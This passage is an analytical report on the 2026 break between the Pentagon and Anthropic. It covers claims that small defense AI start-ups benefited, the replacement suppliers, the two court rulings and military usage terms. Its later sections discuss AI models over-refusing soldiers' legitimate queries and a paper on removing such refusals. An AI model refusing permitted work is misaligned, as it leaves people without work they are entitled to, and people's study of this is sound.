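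The meetings are plausible, and they are the part of the story that best fits the break with Anthropic, because the discussion had moved from whether to buy the software to how soon. But holding a meeting requires very little of the Marine Corps. Marines can also take a prototype into an operation before anyone has paid to field it across the service, so Smack could have met the 2026 goal of being ready for combat operations without winning a production contract.

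### More than a year, or less than six months?

Reuters called the new schedule "an acceleration of more than a year" because it wrongly took fiscal year 2027 to start in October 2027 at the earliest. A federal fiscal year is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* shows, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

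This makes the claimed speed-up twelve months shorter. If the Marine Corps had moved production to a date between 9 April and 31 December 2026, it would have been nine to eighteen months ahead of an October 2027 start. It would have been less than six months ahead of a 1 October 2026 start, and a contract signed in November or December would not have been early.

The real gain could have been larger, because 1 October is only the first day the money could become available. Congress often passes the budget late, and the stopgap laws that fund the government in the meantime generally don't let the Pentagon start new programs. For fiscal 2026, the Congressional Research Service records a lapse in funding from 1 October to 12 November, a stopgap until 30 January, and a second lapse that ended on 3 February. If fiscal 2027 had followed the same schedule, a new production program would have waited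 until February 2027, and a start in June 2026 would have been eight months earlier.

To save more than a year, the Marine Corps would have had to move a purchase planned for late in the fiscal year, such as August 2027, to July 2026 or earlier. Nothing in the story suggests this. Reuters may also have had the right month but the wrong fiscal year. Money that first became available in October 2027 would belong to fiscal 2028, and the original claim would then be correct. We can't rule that out without the Marine Corps' budget documents, but on the facts Reuters reported, the Marine Corps probably saved a matter of months.

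### EdgeRunner's Space Force contract

Saltsman told Reuters that EdgeRunner had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract to get through the Pentagon's procurement process. The Space Force then signed it within weeks of the dispute becoming public. Saltsman said he "can't prove that the Anthropic drama sped this up" but had "a sneaky suspicion it did".

EdgeRunner had announced the contract on 6 April, three days before the story, after more than a year in the procurement system. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents* describes a six-month, fixed-price agreement to install the company's platform in the Space Force's unclassified IL5 environment and build AI agents for particular jobs. One agent was for acquisitions staff, since the contract supports an office that is trying to speed up Space Force purchasing.

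The announcement gives no price and doesn't mention Anthropic. It shows that the Space Force bought the software through the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, an online catalog. The Pentagon had marked EdgeRunner as "awardable" there by May 2025, so the company had completed the first step toward a sale long before the dispute.

A contract that has been waiting for a year may also be signed at any time. Suppose, for illustration, that such a contract has a one-in-ten chance of being signed in any given month. The chance that it is signed in the six weeks between the break and the story is about 13 percent. If the start-ups that a reporter might call had five such contracts waiting between them, the chance that at least one was signed in those weeks is about 50 percent, so one well-timed signature is weak evidence.

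### The Navy and the promise of IL6

EdgeRunner also said that its meetings with the Navy had gone from monthly or every two weeks to several times a week. This is specific and probably true, but the break with Anthropic may not be the reason. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) reported in April that EdgeRunner was working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships, and engineers need to meet more often as such work advances.

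The same article lists EdgeRunner's agreements with Special Operations Command and the school that trains Army special forces. It also lists work with Lockheed Martin on the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, a new system for sharing data with commanders. EdgeRunner had probably begun some of this by 27 February.

EdgeRunner said the military had told the company it could reach the IL6 security level within three months. Saltsman said the process normally takes 18 months or longer.

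Reuters overstated IL6 when it described it as giving access to "secret and top-secret data". The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon office that sets the cloud rules, limits IL6 to Secret data in its *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*. When DISA released the guide, it said that missions above Secret are outside it and follow other policies. A December 2024 rule in STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* sets the same limit. The Navy granted EdgeRunner AI its authorization on 1 June, and the company's announcement, *U.S. Navy Awards EdgeRunner IL6 Authority to Operate*, also referred to "SECRET-level data".

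IL6 approval is valuable because a great deal of military planning happens on Secret networks. But it would not let EdgeRunner handle the most sensitive intelligence, much of which is Top Secret.

The comparison between three months and 18 also overstates the time saved, because 18 months is Saltsman's estimate for the whole process and EdgeRunner had probably completed some of it by April 2026. It was about to install its software at IL5 and had been working for a year with Second Front, whose business is getting software through these reviews. A promise to finish in three months was still fast, but we can't say how much time the military had saved without knowing how much work remained.

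Saltsman, an executive who stood to gain from crediting the Anthropic dispute, attributed the speed only partly to the urgency it had added. He also cited pressure from Pentagon leaders to cut through procurement bureaucracy.

### Second Front's account of demand

Sweatt told Reuters that Second Front had seen "a massive increase in demand from customers and the government" since the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. "Our customers are turning to us as the Pentagon turns to them," he said.

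His evidence could in principle be better than that of the other two executives, because Second Front deals with many software companies and would notice if they all began to hurry at once. But he gave no figures, and his company benefits from more demand for accreditation. He is also not independent of Saltsman, since the two were business partners. Second Front (2025) and EdgeRunner announced their partnership in April 2025 in a joint release in which each chief executive praised the other's company.

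Second Front's orders could have risen even if the Pentagon had not yet asked for anything, because software companies that read about Anthropic's removal may have decided to get their products accredited in the hope of new business. Sweatt says the Pentagon was already asking, but as a supplier to these companies he would know this partly from what they told him.

### Other reasons for the hurry

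On 9 January, seven weeks before the break, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to buy AI faster. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that delays in contracting and in granting authority to operate were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Both kinds of delay were holding EdgeRunner back.

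Small companies stood to benefit from this whatever happened to Anthropic. That same month, Defense One (2026) described the strategy's demand for open systems as "generally seen as favorable to startups". An order from the secretary also takes time to reach the people who sign contracts and security approvals, so we might have expected the first results in about March even if Anthropic had given in.

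The budget is another possible reason, especially for Smack. The company heard nothing from the Marine Corps for months, and for most of that time the Pentagon had no full-year budget. The second funding lapse ended 24 days before Trump's order. Officials who could not plan new spending in December could do so again in late February, and would naturally have started by calling companies whose trials had gone well.

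Small companies also faced a separate problem, because the law behind the government's main research programs for small businesses expired in the autumn of 2025. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Pentagon told companies that existing contracts remained valid but that it was pausing new competitions. Pending awards could go ahead only if money from fiscal 2025 was left. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) explains that Congress did not restore the programs for six months and that the president signed the new law on 13 April. The lapse may have added to the winter's delays, but the programs' return can't have caused the improvement in March, because they were still closed when the Reuters story came out. It is unclear whether Smack or EdgeRunner was relying on them.

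The war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order, is another possible explanation for the rush. Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes on such a scale and at such speed would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. A company that sells software for planning strikes would expect more calls from generals in the first weeks of a war. In August, Markoff himself added another reason to the Anthropic explanation, telling Stone that the urgency came from concern inside the Pentagon about a future war with an equally strong enemy.

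In 2025 the Marine Corps announced Project Dynamis, its own effort to use AI to help commanders decide faster. U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Announces Project Dynamis to Accelerate AI-Powered Decision Advantage* notes that the project had already helped arrange a service-wide contract for Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets. So the Corps was interested in this kind of product before the dispute, and it was already paying Palantir, a much larger company, for one.

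The alarm about depending on Anthropic had already begun in January, and Under Secretary Emil Michael had responded by approaching other big AI companies. The Pentagon could have found its extra suppliers without turning to start-ups.

The break probably does explain some of the calls and meetings the executives described. The Pentagon had told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, which gave anyone using it a practical reason to look for alternatives, and three companies reported a change at about the same time. The break is a weaker explanation for the Space Force contract, which was already in the queue, and for the faster security review, which Hegseth's January orders would explain at least as well.

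### What else was reported in those weeks

Other coverage offers limited support for the executives' accounts. In early March, Defense One quoted Sherman Williams, the investor in defense start-ups, as seeing "strong pull signals from military customers", especially from Special Operations Command and the command responsible for the Pacific. This fits Markoff's account of interest from special operations. But Williams spoke only about a week after the break, so some of the demand he described probably predated it.

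Two days after the Reuters story, Fortune published *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), which included an interview with Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage. He said the company's new government subscriptions had leveled off since January. Ask Sage sells government users a secure way to query commercial language models. About 65 percent of its business was with the Pentagon, and 14,000 government teams subscribed to it, so it should have been among the first to notice if the break had sent the military to every small AI supplier.

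A likely reason is GenAI.mil, the in-house platform that the Pentagon had launched in December and that more than a million people had joined. It competes directly with Ask Sage for unclassified work, but much less with Smack's campaign planning or EdgeRunner's offline assistant. Chaillan had left Ask Sage in February, so he had less reason to exaggerate its sales but may not have known its latest figures. His account doesn't contradict those of the other executives, but it shows that not every small supplier saw a rush.

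German also spoke to Brian Raymond, who runs Unstructured, a company that prepares messy files so that AI models can search them. Raymond expected demand to rise too, but he attributed this to GenAI.mil, which was making the models available to more people.

Contract records would be better evidence than interviews, but few are available. There appears to be no public record of Smack's military contracts, and EdgeRunner's own announcement is the only source for the terms of its Space Force deal. Public databases cover some kinds of agreement poorly, so the lack of records is not suspicious in itself.

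Smack Technologies' own statements are also hard to reconcile. On 2 March, before Hegseth signed the formal designation, Smack said it had "already secured" contracts with the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, which tests new equipment and tactics, and the Joint Fires Network, a program for coordinating strikes between the services. In August, Stone reported a July announcement by Smack that it had won two prototype contracts from the same customers. These may have been new contracts, or Smack may have announced the old ones again. Either way, both were Smack customers before the break.

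### Evidence that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Possible cause | Starting date | What should have sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Work already under way | 2025 | Only products that had done well in trials |
| Hegseth's orders | 9 January 2026 | Contracts and security approvals for AI companies of every size |
| End of the funding lapses | 3 February 2026 | New contracts of every kind, including those unrelated to AI |
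| Removal of Anthropic | 27 February 2026 | Products that could do Claude's work, at offices that had been using it |
| War with Iran | 28 February 2026 | Targeting and planning software, especially for the command running the war |

The last two began a day apart, so the timing of a call doesn't show which one prompted it. Knowing who called would help more. The war could easily explain new interest in Smack's strike planning, but it doesn't explain well why the Space Force wanted help with its purchasing. If most of the callers were offices that had just lost Claude, that would be good evidence for the executives' version.

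The most useful evidence on the Space Force contract would be the document that set aside the money. If an official signed it before 27 February, the break did not cause the award, although it might have sped up the final signature. For IL6, the Navy could compare EdgeRunner's review with those of other software it approved in 2026. If ordinary logistics programs were also approved in three months, Hegseth's campaign against delays explains the speed.

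The Marine Corps' spending would be the hardest evidence to dismiss. According to Smack, the service had planned to pay for production from its fiscal 2027 budget, so starting before October 2026 would have required money from elsewhere. Moving that money could require a written request with a date, an amount and a reason. A request that cited the loss of Claude would support Markoff's account far better than any number of meetings.

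## Who took over Anthropic's work (May to December 2026)

Large companies took over most of Claude's work on classified systems. On 1 May 2026, three weeks after the Reuters story about small suppliers, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then owned Elon Musk's xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Oracle and Reflection AI. Reflection was the only one of modest size, and neither Smack nor EdgeRunner was included.

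### Eight agreements and few details

The Pentagon named seven companies in the morning and added Oracle a few hours later. Officials said in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that the companies would supply both IL6 and "IL7" systems. "IL7" is an informal label for more highly classified networks. They gave the purpose as "lawful operational use", a version of the lawful-use standard that Anthropic had refused. Oracle (2026) shortened this to "lawful use" in its announcement.

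Only some of the eight companies could do what Claude had done. OpenAI, Google and xAI make frontier models, so they were the most direct replacements. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle mainly provide the data centers and cloud services those models would run on. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Oracle already ran government systems up to the Top Secret level. Nvidia makes the chips on which most AI runs, and it also publishes open-weight models.

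It is also unclear how much work the agreements involved. A Pentagon spokesperson said some of the companies were already under contract while others were still settling the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available or how much, if anything, it was paying.

At least two of the companies had agreed to classified work well before May. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited a 23 February report of xAI's deal, four days before President Trump's order against Anthropic. OpenAI published its agreement on 28 February, the day after the order. The Pentagon had therefore signed up two other makers of frontier models more than a month before Reuters reported the rush to small companies.

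Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC on 1 May that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He said the department had deliberately signed up companies with proprietary models, companies with infrastructure, and makers of open-source AI, which he called a new effort for the Pentagon. Reflection belonged to the open-source group.

### Reflection AI

Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection in 2024. The company first worked on AI that writes software, then set out to build large open-weight models as an American alternative to Chinese ones. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion at an $8 billion valuation, in a round led by Nvidia. The $2 billion is small by OpenAI's standards, but it is about sixty times what Smack had raised by March 2026. Reflection's place on the list is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon was turning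 to companies like Smack.

The Pentagon had a good reason to want an open-weight supplier. Michael's complaint about Anthropic was that a company might withdraw its model or change it in a way the military didn't want. The Pentagon could avoid that problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines. A strong American open-weight model would also help companies such as EdgeRunner, which adapt models that others have released.

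Reflection had no public models, so the Pentagon couldn't have chosen it for their track record. Warren wrote on 6 July that the company "has yet to publicly release any AI model". Her source was a Guardian article from 1 May, the day of the announcement, so her statement is best supported for that date. Officials may have tested an unreleased model privately, or they may have signed an agreement with a promising company at little cost and left the testing for later. The second explanation would not be very surprising, since no payment was disclosed.

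### Warren's questions

Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Hegseth why the department had picked Reflection and what criteria it had used. She also asked whether any Pentagon official had communicated about the award with Donald Trump Jr. or anyone representing him. Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner in 1789 Capital, a venture firm that invested in Reflection's 2025 funding round. Warren offered no evidence that he had played any part in the Pentagon's choice, and his firm's investment alone doesn't show that he did.

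She also requested the full text of all eight contracts, including changes that either side had proposed, and asked whether their terms were identical. She asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic in February, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since then. Other questions covered surveillance, autonomous weapons and how the department compares the accuracy of different models for a given task. She asked for answers by 20 July, unclassified where possible.

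The question about narrower language matters most for judging the break. The Pentagon had told Anthropic it could not run a department of three million people around one supplier's exceptions. If it then accepted an exception from OpenAI or Google, that argument would look much weaker, and Anthropic could say the Pentagon had punished it for something a competitor was allowed to do. If all eight signed the same unrestricted terms, Michael could say he had treated everyone alike.

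Warren firmly opposes the policy. She called the war with Iran illegal in the same letter, and she had already written to Hegseth about Anthropic in March. But her questions about the contracts are factual, and Hegseth could answer most of them by releasing the documents.

### Taking Claude out

Trump's six-month phase-out period ended on 27 August, and the chief information officer's 180-day period ended on 1 September. The department appears to have missed both dates by a few weeks. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Michael said the work on Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, had moved "months ago".

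Michael, who was reporting on his own project, didn't explain what the 90 percent measured. It could be a share of systems, users or total work, and these might differ a great deal. An office with one unusual program built around Claude would add very little to a count of users but might be the hardest to move.

The move took months because replacing a language model in a military system requires rewriting its instructions, checking the new model's answers on real tasks and getting approval to run it on classified networks. People had adjusted the existing instructions until Claude followed them reliably, and another model may respond to them differently. Palantir had an advantage because Maven was already on those networks, so the company could put a new model inside a system the military knew.

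This is bad news for a start-up that hoped to replace Claude directly. Maven was the largest known use of Claude in military operations, and Palantir kept Maven. The models Michael named as Claude's replacements came from OpenAI and xAI.

### GenAI.mil and the complaints about it

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, started with Google's Gemini, and officials planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. The dispute stopped the plan for Claude, but ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Both had approval for IL5. The military version of ChatGPT is for document-heavy work, such as policy, logistics and administration.

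GenAI.mil didn't take over Claude's classified work, although people sometimes discuss the two together. Claude was never on GenAI.mil, and Anthropic lost the chance to reach a very large number of new users there.

Even OpenAI needed almost seven months to get ChatGPT onto GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal. The Pentagon had announced the plan in early February, and in June an OpenAI manager still expected a July launch, according to Edwards. EdgeRunner, which has a few dozen employees at most, obtained IL6 authorization from the Navy on 1 June to handle secret data on one network, before ChatGPT appeared on the portal. A small company therefore isn't always slower, although the two approvals covered different systems and GenAI.mil serves far more people.

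By May, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and entered what the War Department called "tens of millions of prompts". If the total was 50 million, each person had entered an average of about 38 prompts in five months, or fewer than two a week. Some of them had joined recently, and a few enthusiasts probably account for much of the total. Many others seem to have tried it a few times and stopped.

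Michael praised Claude's replacements, saying that troops using Maven who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT "have liked it a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok "way faster than both of them". He gave no test results. The comparison was also probably unfair to Anthropic. The Pentagon had little reason to approve new versions of Claude after February, so troops were probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude that was at least six months old.

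Two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent gave mixed accounts of GenAI.mil. One used it for everything possible and had told subordinates to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The other paid for Claude privately and said 20 minutes with it at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. This official couldn't connect other software to GenAI.mil, use it inside an email inbox or build agents.

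The last complaint is odd, since the War Department was advertising "hundreds of thousands of agents" on the platform and its staff were training sailors to build them. The official may have lacked access to them, or may have meant something more capable than the simple assistants the department was counting as agents. Either way, the complaints are about the tools around the models, so adding ChatGPT and Grok would not fix them. A small company that connects models to the software people already use might find customers in the department.

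### Why there were two court cases

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws on 3 March. Congress had set up a separate route for challenging a designation under each law, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It filed one in the federal district court in San Francisco, which hears ordinary complaints against the government. It had to file the other directly with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which has sole power to review exclusions under the newer law.

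| | 2010 law (section 3252) | 2018 law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or conduct that would "otherwise subvert" a system | A similar list, ending in a broader word, "manipulate" |
| What the Pentagon barred | Anthropic's products in sensitive national-security systems | Anthropic's products in any work for the Pentagon, including contractors' work |
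| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Either designation alone barred Anthropic from selling to the Pentagon, so the company had to overturn both before it could sell there again.

### The rulings from March to August

Anthropic won first in San Francisco. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restored the situation before Trump's post. It blocked the first designation, Trump's government-wide ban, and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. But Lin said she was not requiring the Pentagon to use Claude or stopping it from moving to other suppliers. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency suspension of her order, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

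On 8 April, the day before the Reuters story about small companies, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The three judges weighed the harm to each side and did not try to answer what they called the case's "novel and difficult questions". They thought Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but that forcing the military to keep using an unwanted supplier during a war would be worse.

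The judges cited two statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as signs that the damage to the company was limited. He had reassured customers in March that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of them unaffected, and he had told staff that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app had reached second place in the App Store. The judges still accepted that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges", and they scheduled the argument for 19 May, which is fast for a case of this kind.

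Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness". That was an exaggeration, because the court had put off the main questions, but the decision had a large practical effect. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic could keep working with other government agencies but not with the Pentagon, and defense contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work. Anyone deciding in April whether to wait for Claude's return had a good reason to look for an alternative.

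Lin made her final decision on 27 August, and Anthropic won most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for speech protected by the First Amendment, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the 2010 law allowed. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, but Lin concluded that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism.

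Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found that five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken no final action that she could overturn. She also repeated that the Pentagon was free to choose its own supplier.

### The September ruling for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

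According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the case depended largely on the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that its good intentions are irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

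Anthropic had answered that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has it. The majority accepted that this might be true of a given version but said the Pentagon would need new ones because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Each new version would come with whatever behavior Anthropic had trained into it. This is a better argument than Michael's original claim that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. But Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) shows that Katsas relied on that fear too, writing of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

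Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" comes in a list with words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judges often read a general word in the light of its neighbors, and on that reading it covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what it would not allow. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept whatever the secretary demanded or "risk being designated a national security threat". (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition of a risk, which must be a slip, since that was the majority's view.)

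Her warning also applies to small companies, because every developer shapes its model's behavior in training and most models refuse some requests. If a start-up sold the Pentagon a planning tool that would not schedule strikes near hospitals, an official could, under the majority's reading, call this manipulation that denies a function, even if the company had disclosed the limit in its brochure. The Pentagon would be unlikely to do this to a supplier it wanted to keep, but the supplier would know it was possible.

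The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, whose definition is narrower. So the decisions can both be right about what the two laws mean, but they are much harder to reconcile on the First Amendment. Lin found that the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

There is evidence for each view. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports the D.C. Circuit, because Anthropic could have avoided the designation by accepting the term. On the other side, Anthropic had worked under the same two restrictions for two years without anyone calling it a security risk, and Hegseth dwelt on its "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Government lawyers later argued that the company could secretly alter its model whatever the contract said. Lin took this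 as a concession that signing would not have spared Anthropic the designation, but may have read too much into a brief written months later, when relations had collapsed.

The two courts also disagreed about procedure. Hegseth had skipped the advance notice that the 2018 law normally requires, citing urgency. The D.C. Circuit found that any mistake was harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's reply and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision. On the parallel question under the 2010 law, Lin had found that the government hadn't shown any urgency.

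### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its active judges instead of the three-judge panel. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or bad motive.

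A week later, 17 former national-security officials filed a brief in support. They had served in administrations of both parties, though the best known, Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, held their most senior posts under Democratic presidents. They argued that the security rationale was a pretext, because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before it produced a formal justification. They also warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported on 21 October. They claimed that "no other court can revisit it", which is true of other appeals courts but not of the Supreme Court.

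The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Those cases show that the judges are willing to do this, but we can't tell how often they do it without knowing how many similar requests they turned down. Appeals courts reject the great majority of such requests, though a dissent and a conflicting decision in San Francisco make Anthropic's stronger than most.

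### Whether Anthropic could return

A win in court would remove the ban but would not restore Anthropic's old work. Lin said repeatedly that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, and the January memorandum would still require any new AI contract to include the lawful-use standard. Anthropic could regain the work only if the Pentagon changed its terms or Anthropic gave up the two limits over which it lost the business.

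A political settlement looked possible in the spring. On 17 April, Amodei talked to White House officials about Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities. Later that month, Trump said that Anthropic was "shaping up", according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). Michael said on 1 May that the company was still a supply-chain risk, but he called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

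By then the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos. So at least one part of the department was willing to work with Anthropic when it badly wanted something the company had. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate on such projects with a supplier it considered dangerous.

The May agreements may have been partly meant to bring Anthropic back on the Pentagon's terms. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push the company to drop its objections. On 21 October, Vincent described the two sides as still at an impasse. By then the Pentagon needed a compromise much less than it had in February, because Maven was running on other models.

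If Anthropic returns, it will probably be one supplier among several. Michael has said he wants all the big AI companies, on identical terms, so the presence of OpenAI and xAI would not keep Claude out. But Anthropic would have to persuade offices that had just spent months moving work off Claude to move some of it back.

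## The usage terms the smaller companies accept

None of the small AI companies appears to have asked the Pentagon for limits like the two that Anthropic kept. The executives who have spoken about it say the military should control what it buys, which is roughly what the lawful-use standard requires. But the companies haven't published their military contracts, so the evidence comes mainly from interviews, how their products work, and a study of how often AI models refuse soldiers' questions.

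### Three kinds of limit

A supplier can limit military use of its AI by contract. Anthropic did this, but it could not see what users typed on classified systems, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow the terms. A supplier in that position might learn of a breach only from a news story.

A supplier can also control where the model runs. If users have to reach it through a data center, somebody can log their requests and cut off their access. Once the model is on a laptop in the field, nobody outside the unit can do either.

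The supplier can also train the model to refuse certain requests. This works even on a disconnected laptop, but it is crude because the model can't check who is asking or why. It may refuse a bomb-disposal technician's question because it resembles a bomber's.

The three don't have to match. A company could agree in its contract to allow every lawful use and then deliver a model that refuses most questions about weapons.

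### What the companies have said

Andrew Markoff, Smack's chief executive, believes the people who make sure the technology "is used ethically need to be in a uniform". He told Knight that service members take an oath to serve "honorably, lawfully, in accordance with the rules of war".

That position is convenient for Smack, whose main product, Omega, plans strikes. But Anthropic's two limits would have restricted Smack very little. Officers adjust the plans Omega proposes, so it is not a fully autonomous weapon, and it has no obvious use in watching Americans.

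Omega raises a problem that neither limit covers. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues point out in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that software that advises commanders can shape targeting in ways that are hard to audit. Diplomats have debated autonomous weapons for about a decade but have paid much less attention to these advisory systems. If Omega repairs a disrupted plan in seconds, as Smack claims, an officer may feel pressure to approve the new plan almost as fast.

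EdgeRunner's staff, including both founders, set out the company's position on refusals in a March 2026 paper, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues). When a soldier gives a model a legitimate query, they write, "it must not refuse to answer". By "legitimate" they presumably mean questions that serve a lawful mission under the law of armed conflict, since they excluded requests about illegal activities from one of their test sets. They would remove only the safety behaviors that stop soldiers from doing their jobs, and they think many others, such as those against harassment or exposing personal information, should stay.

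Reflection AI joined the May agreements for "lawful operational use", but neither side has released the text. Claw Times, a little-known site summarizing The Guardian, reported that Reflection and six larger companies had accepted identical "any lawful use" language. This is possible but doubtful, because a Pentagon spokesperson said at the time that some companies were still settling the details, and Senator Warren was asking in July whether the terms matched.

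webAI, Second Front and IntelliGenesis don't appear to have published any rules on military use. webAI advertises the customer's control over the model, so a supplier's veto would contradict its own sales pitch. Second Front mostly hosts other companies' software, and any limits would probably come from those companies.

A small company with no published policy is less unusual than it may seem. Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its rules for military use. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she describes the big companies' policies as deliberately vague and frequently revised, which keeps their leaders' options open. OpenAI had a ban on all military use when she joined in 2021 and dropped it in 2024. Outsiders could at least see that OpenAI had changed its rules, but Smack has no published rules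 for them to compare.

### OpenAI's cloud-only deployment

OODA Loop's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* notes that OpenAI agreed to the lawful-use standard Anthropic had rejected, but claimed the same two restrictions Anthropic had wanted.

OpenAI based much of its case on the cloud-only limit in its contract. Katrina Mulligan argued that this limit rules out autonomous weapons, because they need a model on board. OpenAI also cited its technical safeguards and said its staff would stay involved.

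The cloud-only rule has a large gap. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national-security law, points out that an AI in a data center can steer a weapon remotely, just as a human pilot steers a drone. The rule keeps OpenAI's models out of weapons that must go on choosing targets after the enemy has jammed their radios, but not out of weapons with a good connection.

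The technical safeguards might close this gap, but only if OpenAI is allowed to block lawful uses, the same power over which the Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic. The anonymous writers thought everything depended on whether OpenAI had this power, and they found it strange that the company had disclosed so little about it.

Smack and EdgeRunner sell the kind of local deployment that OpenAI's rule excludes. Local deployment also suits government policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which the military depends. A model on the military's own hardware meets that requirement almost automatically, as long as it needs no license check or other contact with the supplier.

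### What open-weight licenses require

EdgeRunner might inherit usage terms from the models it adapts. These include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Mistral Small 3.2, from the French company Mistral. A newer model, EdgeRunner Medium, is based on Mistral Small 3.2.

Both original models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. Anyone may use, modify and sell the software if they pass on the license, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The license doesn't prohibit military use, so EdgeRunner doesn't need permission from OpenAI or Mistral to sell to the Space Force.

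OpenAI has suggested that other rules apply too. In February 2026 a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that a Pentagon drone-swarm trial using its open models would have to comply with OpenAI's usage policy. Shoker observes that this could mean several things. The trial used AI to turn spoken orders into digital commands, and a reader could see this as helping to build a weapon or see the voice tool as separate from the weapon.

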